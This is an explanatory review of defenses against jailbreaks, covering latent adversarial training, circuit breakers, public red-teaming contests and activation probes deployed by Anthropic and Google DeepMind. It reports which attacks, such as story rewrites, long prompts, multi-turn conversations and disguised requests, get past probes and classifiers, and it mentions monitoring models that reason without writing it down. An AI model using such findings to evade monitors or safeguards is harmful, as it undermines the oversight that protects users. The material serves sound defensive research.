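These methods train on different perturbations than circuit breakers and the 2024 LAT model did, so they may not fail as those defenses did. But standard attacks also rarely succeeded against the earlier defenses before anyone seriously tried to break them, so low success rates for standard attacks don't show whether the newer methods would hold up.

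The missing tests should be feasible. Shah and colleagues trained each of their jailbreak attackers on only about 1,800 attempts, and some of their target models were the same size as those used in most LAT research. The lack of official code has been an obstacle to testing ReFAT. Chen and colleagues did not release their code until October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to attack their method.

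## Red-teaming contests and deployed systems

In public contests and commercial products, models face many more attackers than in a laboratory, and those attackers choose their own methods. Results from these settings could show whether step 4 of the durability argument holds in practice, but very few concern latent adversarial training.

### What developers have said about their training

No developer appears to have said publicly that it trains a production model with LAT or trains one to withstand the loss of a refusal direction. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plans (Shah and colleagues) describe LAT as a research method. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the safeguards around Anthropic's Claude models, cites it only as related work. Companies rarely publish everything they do in safety training, so some may use LAT without saying so.

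There is clearer evidence for circuit breakers, which the security company Gray Swan uses in its commercial model, Cygnet.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) give one reason for adding safeguards outside the model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they write that current methods of training models to reject harmful requests are not robust enough, and cite the 2025 audit of 12 defenses.

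### Public contests

Gray Swan's *Ultimate Jailbreaking Arena* (2024) let the public attack 25 anonymized models through a chat window. The models came from Gray Swan and other developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To break one, a participant had to get harmful answers to three set requests. The contest opened on September 7, and by September 11 participants had broken 22 of the models. The remaining three were all versions of Cygnet.

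This is a good result for Cygnet, especially because the first person to break one of the last five models would win $2,000, twice the usual prize. But Gray Swan posted that update while the contest was still running, and didn't say how many people had taken part or how long it took for the first break to happen. The contest was due to end only when at least ten people had broken every model, so Gray Swan evidently expected all the models to be broken.

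A month earlier, the red-teamers hired by Li and colleagues had broken another version of Cygnet on 70.4% of requests. In Gray Swan's chat window, that version ended the conversation when its circuit breaker detected harm, but the red-teamers used an API that let them continue. The 70.4% counts only breaks that came before the circuit breaker triggered, and including later ones raises it to 77.5%. A model's resistance to attack can therefore depend on how the company builds the product around it.

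We can't tell how much of Cygnet's resistance comes from circuit breakers. According to *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Cygnet also uses undisclosed defenses, and the success rate of one automated attack on it ranged from 5% in one setup to at least 67% in another.

The closest thing to field evidence on LAT is still the work of these hired red-teamers. One who knew the ordinary Llama 3 thought the LAT version was only slightly harder to break.

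Later contests have been larger, but they tested AI agents, which use tools and act on a user's behalf. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest that Gray Swan ran in spring 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules in 44 simulated scenarios. About one attempt in 29 succeeded, and every model broke the rules repeatedly. The researchers later tried a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models, and most of the models broke the rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts.

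Attacks found on one model often worked on others, especially those from the same developer, and attacks that beat the more robust models transferred best. The researchers suggest that the models share underlying weaknesses. This only loosely supports step 1, because two models can share a weakness unrelated to a refusal direction. The contest also compared whole models from different companies, so we can't tell from it what any one training method contributed.

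Gray Swan has since held repeated prompt injection contests, with rounds from late 2025 to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Participants try to make an agent leak data or move money, for example, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model would refuse a harmful request from its own user.

### Anthropic's probes

The main publicly documented use of activations against misuse is to read them with probes while the model runs. A probe adds very little computation because the model has already produced the activations. Unlike latent adversarial training, it doesn't change the model's weights.

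Anthropic developed a two-stage system to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At each token, a probe reads the activations from all layers and computes

score = w · (activations from all layers) + b

Here w and b come from training on labeled harmful and harmless conversations. The system averages the scores over recent tokens, so that one unusual token doesn't set off an alarm. If the average passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the text itself. The system then combines the two:

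final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe keeps running while the model writes its answer. This may help against some jailbreaks, because *HARC* found that signals of harmfulness can recover once a model starts answering.

Anthropic tried the system on real traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025, in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system's decisions are recorded but don't affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so at most 0.05% of traffic was flagged by mistake.

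Cunningham and colleagues also had people attack the system for prize money. Participants looked for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight questions about these weapons. The researchers called a jailbreak high-risk if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to discover. The table compares this system with three others the group tested.

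| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Worked on all eight questions | Traffic flagged | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

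The probe clearly made the system cheaper to run, but participants found too few jailbreaks to show that it also made the system safer. If they had kept finding high-risk jailbreaks at the rate in the third row, they would have had about a 48% chance of finding one or none in 198,000 attempts. Even at the rate in the first row, the chance would have been about 12%. The protected model and some of the questions and prizes also differed between some of the tests.

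Experts working outside the prize program found jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions against the system in the third row, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The zeros in the table therefore don't mean that no such jailbreak exists.

As automated tools improve, hours of human work may become a poor measure of how hard a system is to attack. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its prize program combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with several months of human attacks on its biological-weapons classifiers.

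Even a successful attack may be less useful if it has to get past monitors. Cunningham's group tested two attacks that disguised both the request and the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. The group warns that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The group also tested the probe separately, on about 7,000 recorded exchanges of people trying to jailbreak a model. The attack success rate against it was about 1.4%, close to that of the classifier built from Haiku. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and their scores were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers. However, the evaluation was static, and the researchers used the same exchanges to choose how to weight the two scores. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

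### Google DeepMind's probes

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues tested several designs that read only the user's side of the conversation. The table compares two of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the same prompts. The simple probe averages a linear score over the whole prompt. The selected probe computes a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and takes the highest, so that a long harmless passage doesn't dilute the score of a short harmful one.

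| Test | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Security questions that resemble attacks | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| **Harmful prompts missed** | | | |
| Short, plain requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
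| Existing jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe missed most of the existing jailbreaks, but the selected probe caught nearly all of them. The activations therefore still contained signs of harm that the simple probe couldn't use but LAT might. However, the researchers seem not to have checked whether these jailbreaks worked, and a prompt that the model would refuse anyway is probably easier to detect.

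The stories were harder to detect, even though nobody had tailored them to the probe. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each one in a single attempt, and the researchers kept only those that led to a harmful answer. Kramár's group acknowledge that their techniques do little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

These error rates come from test sets and may differ in production. Even if they hold, a company might not want to refuse every request that a probe flags. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. At its error rates on short attacks and ordinary coding requests, the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks in a million prompts and wrongly flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. Only about 1.3% of its alarms would be correct.

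Kramár's group therefore recommends combining the probe with a language model. The system relies on the probe when its score is very high or very low, and sends the other prompts to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide.

### Monitors for the model's own behavior

Anthropic also monitors activations for signs that the model itself is misbehaving. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may miss problems. Anthropic's interpretability team is developing tools that translate internal activity into text, and the company already uses monitors based on them in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary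 line of defense. This judgment doesn't directly apply to probes for weapons or cyberattack requests, because their task is narrower.

### Identifying what stopped an attack

When an attack on a deployed system fails, outsiders usually can't tell whether the model's training, a probe or another classifier stopped it. Contests and prize programs can measure the time and effort needed to break the whole system, but they can't show what LAT would add to it.

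LAT could be useful as one layer of such a system even if attackers can beat it on its own. Suppose 20% of attacks get past the model's training and a monitor misses 10% of attacks. Then 2% of attacks succeed if these failures are independent, but 10% succeed if every attack the monitor misses also gets past the model.

LAT and probes might often fail together, because both depend on how the model represents a request internally. A disguise that keeps the model from recognizing harm could defeat both. A separate classifier that reads the text depends less on the model's activations, so it may complement LAT better than a probe would.

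A developer could measure the effect of latent adversarial training (LAT) by having people attack two versions of the same model, one trained with LAT and one without, with the same monitors and prizes. No company appears to have published such a comparison.
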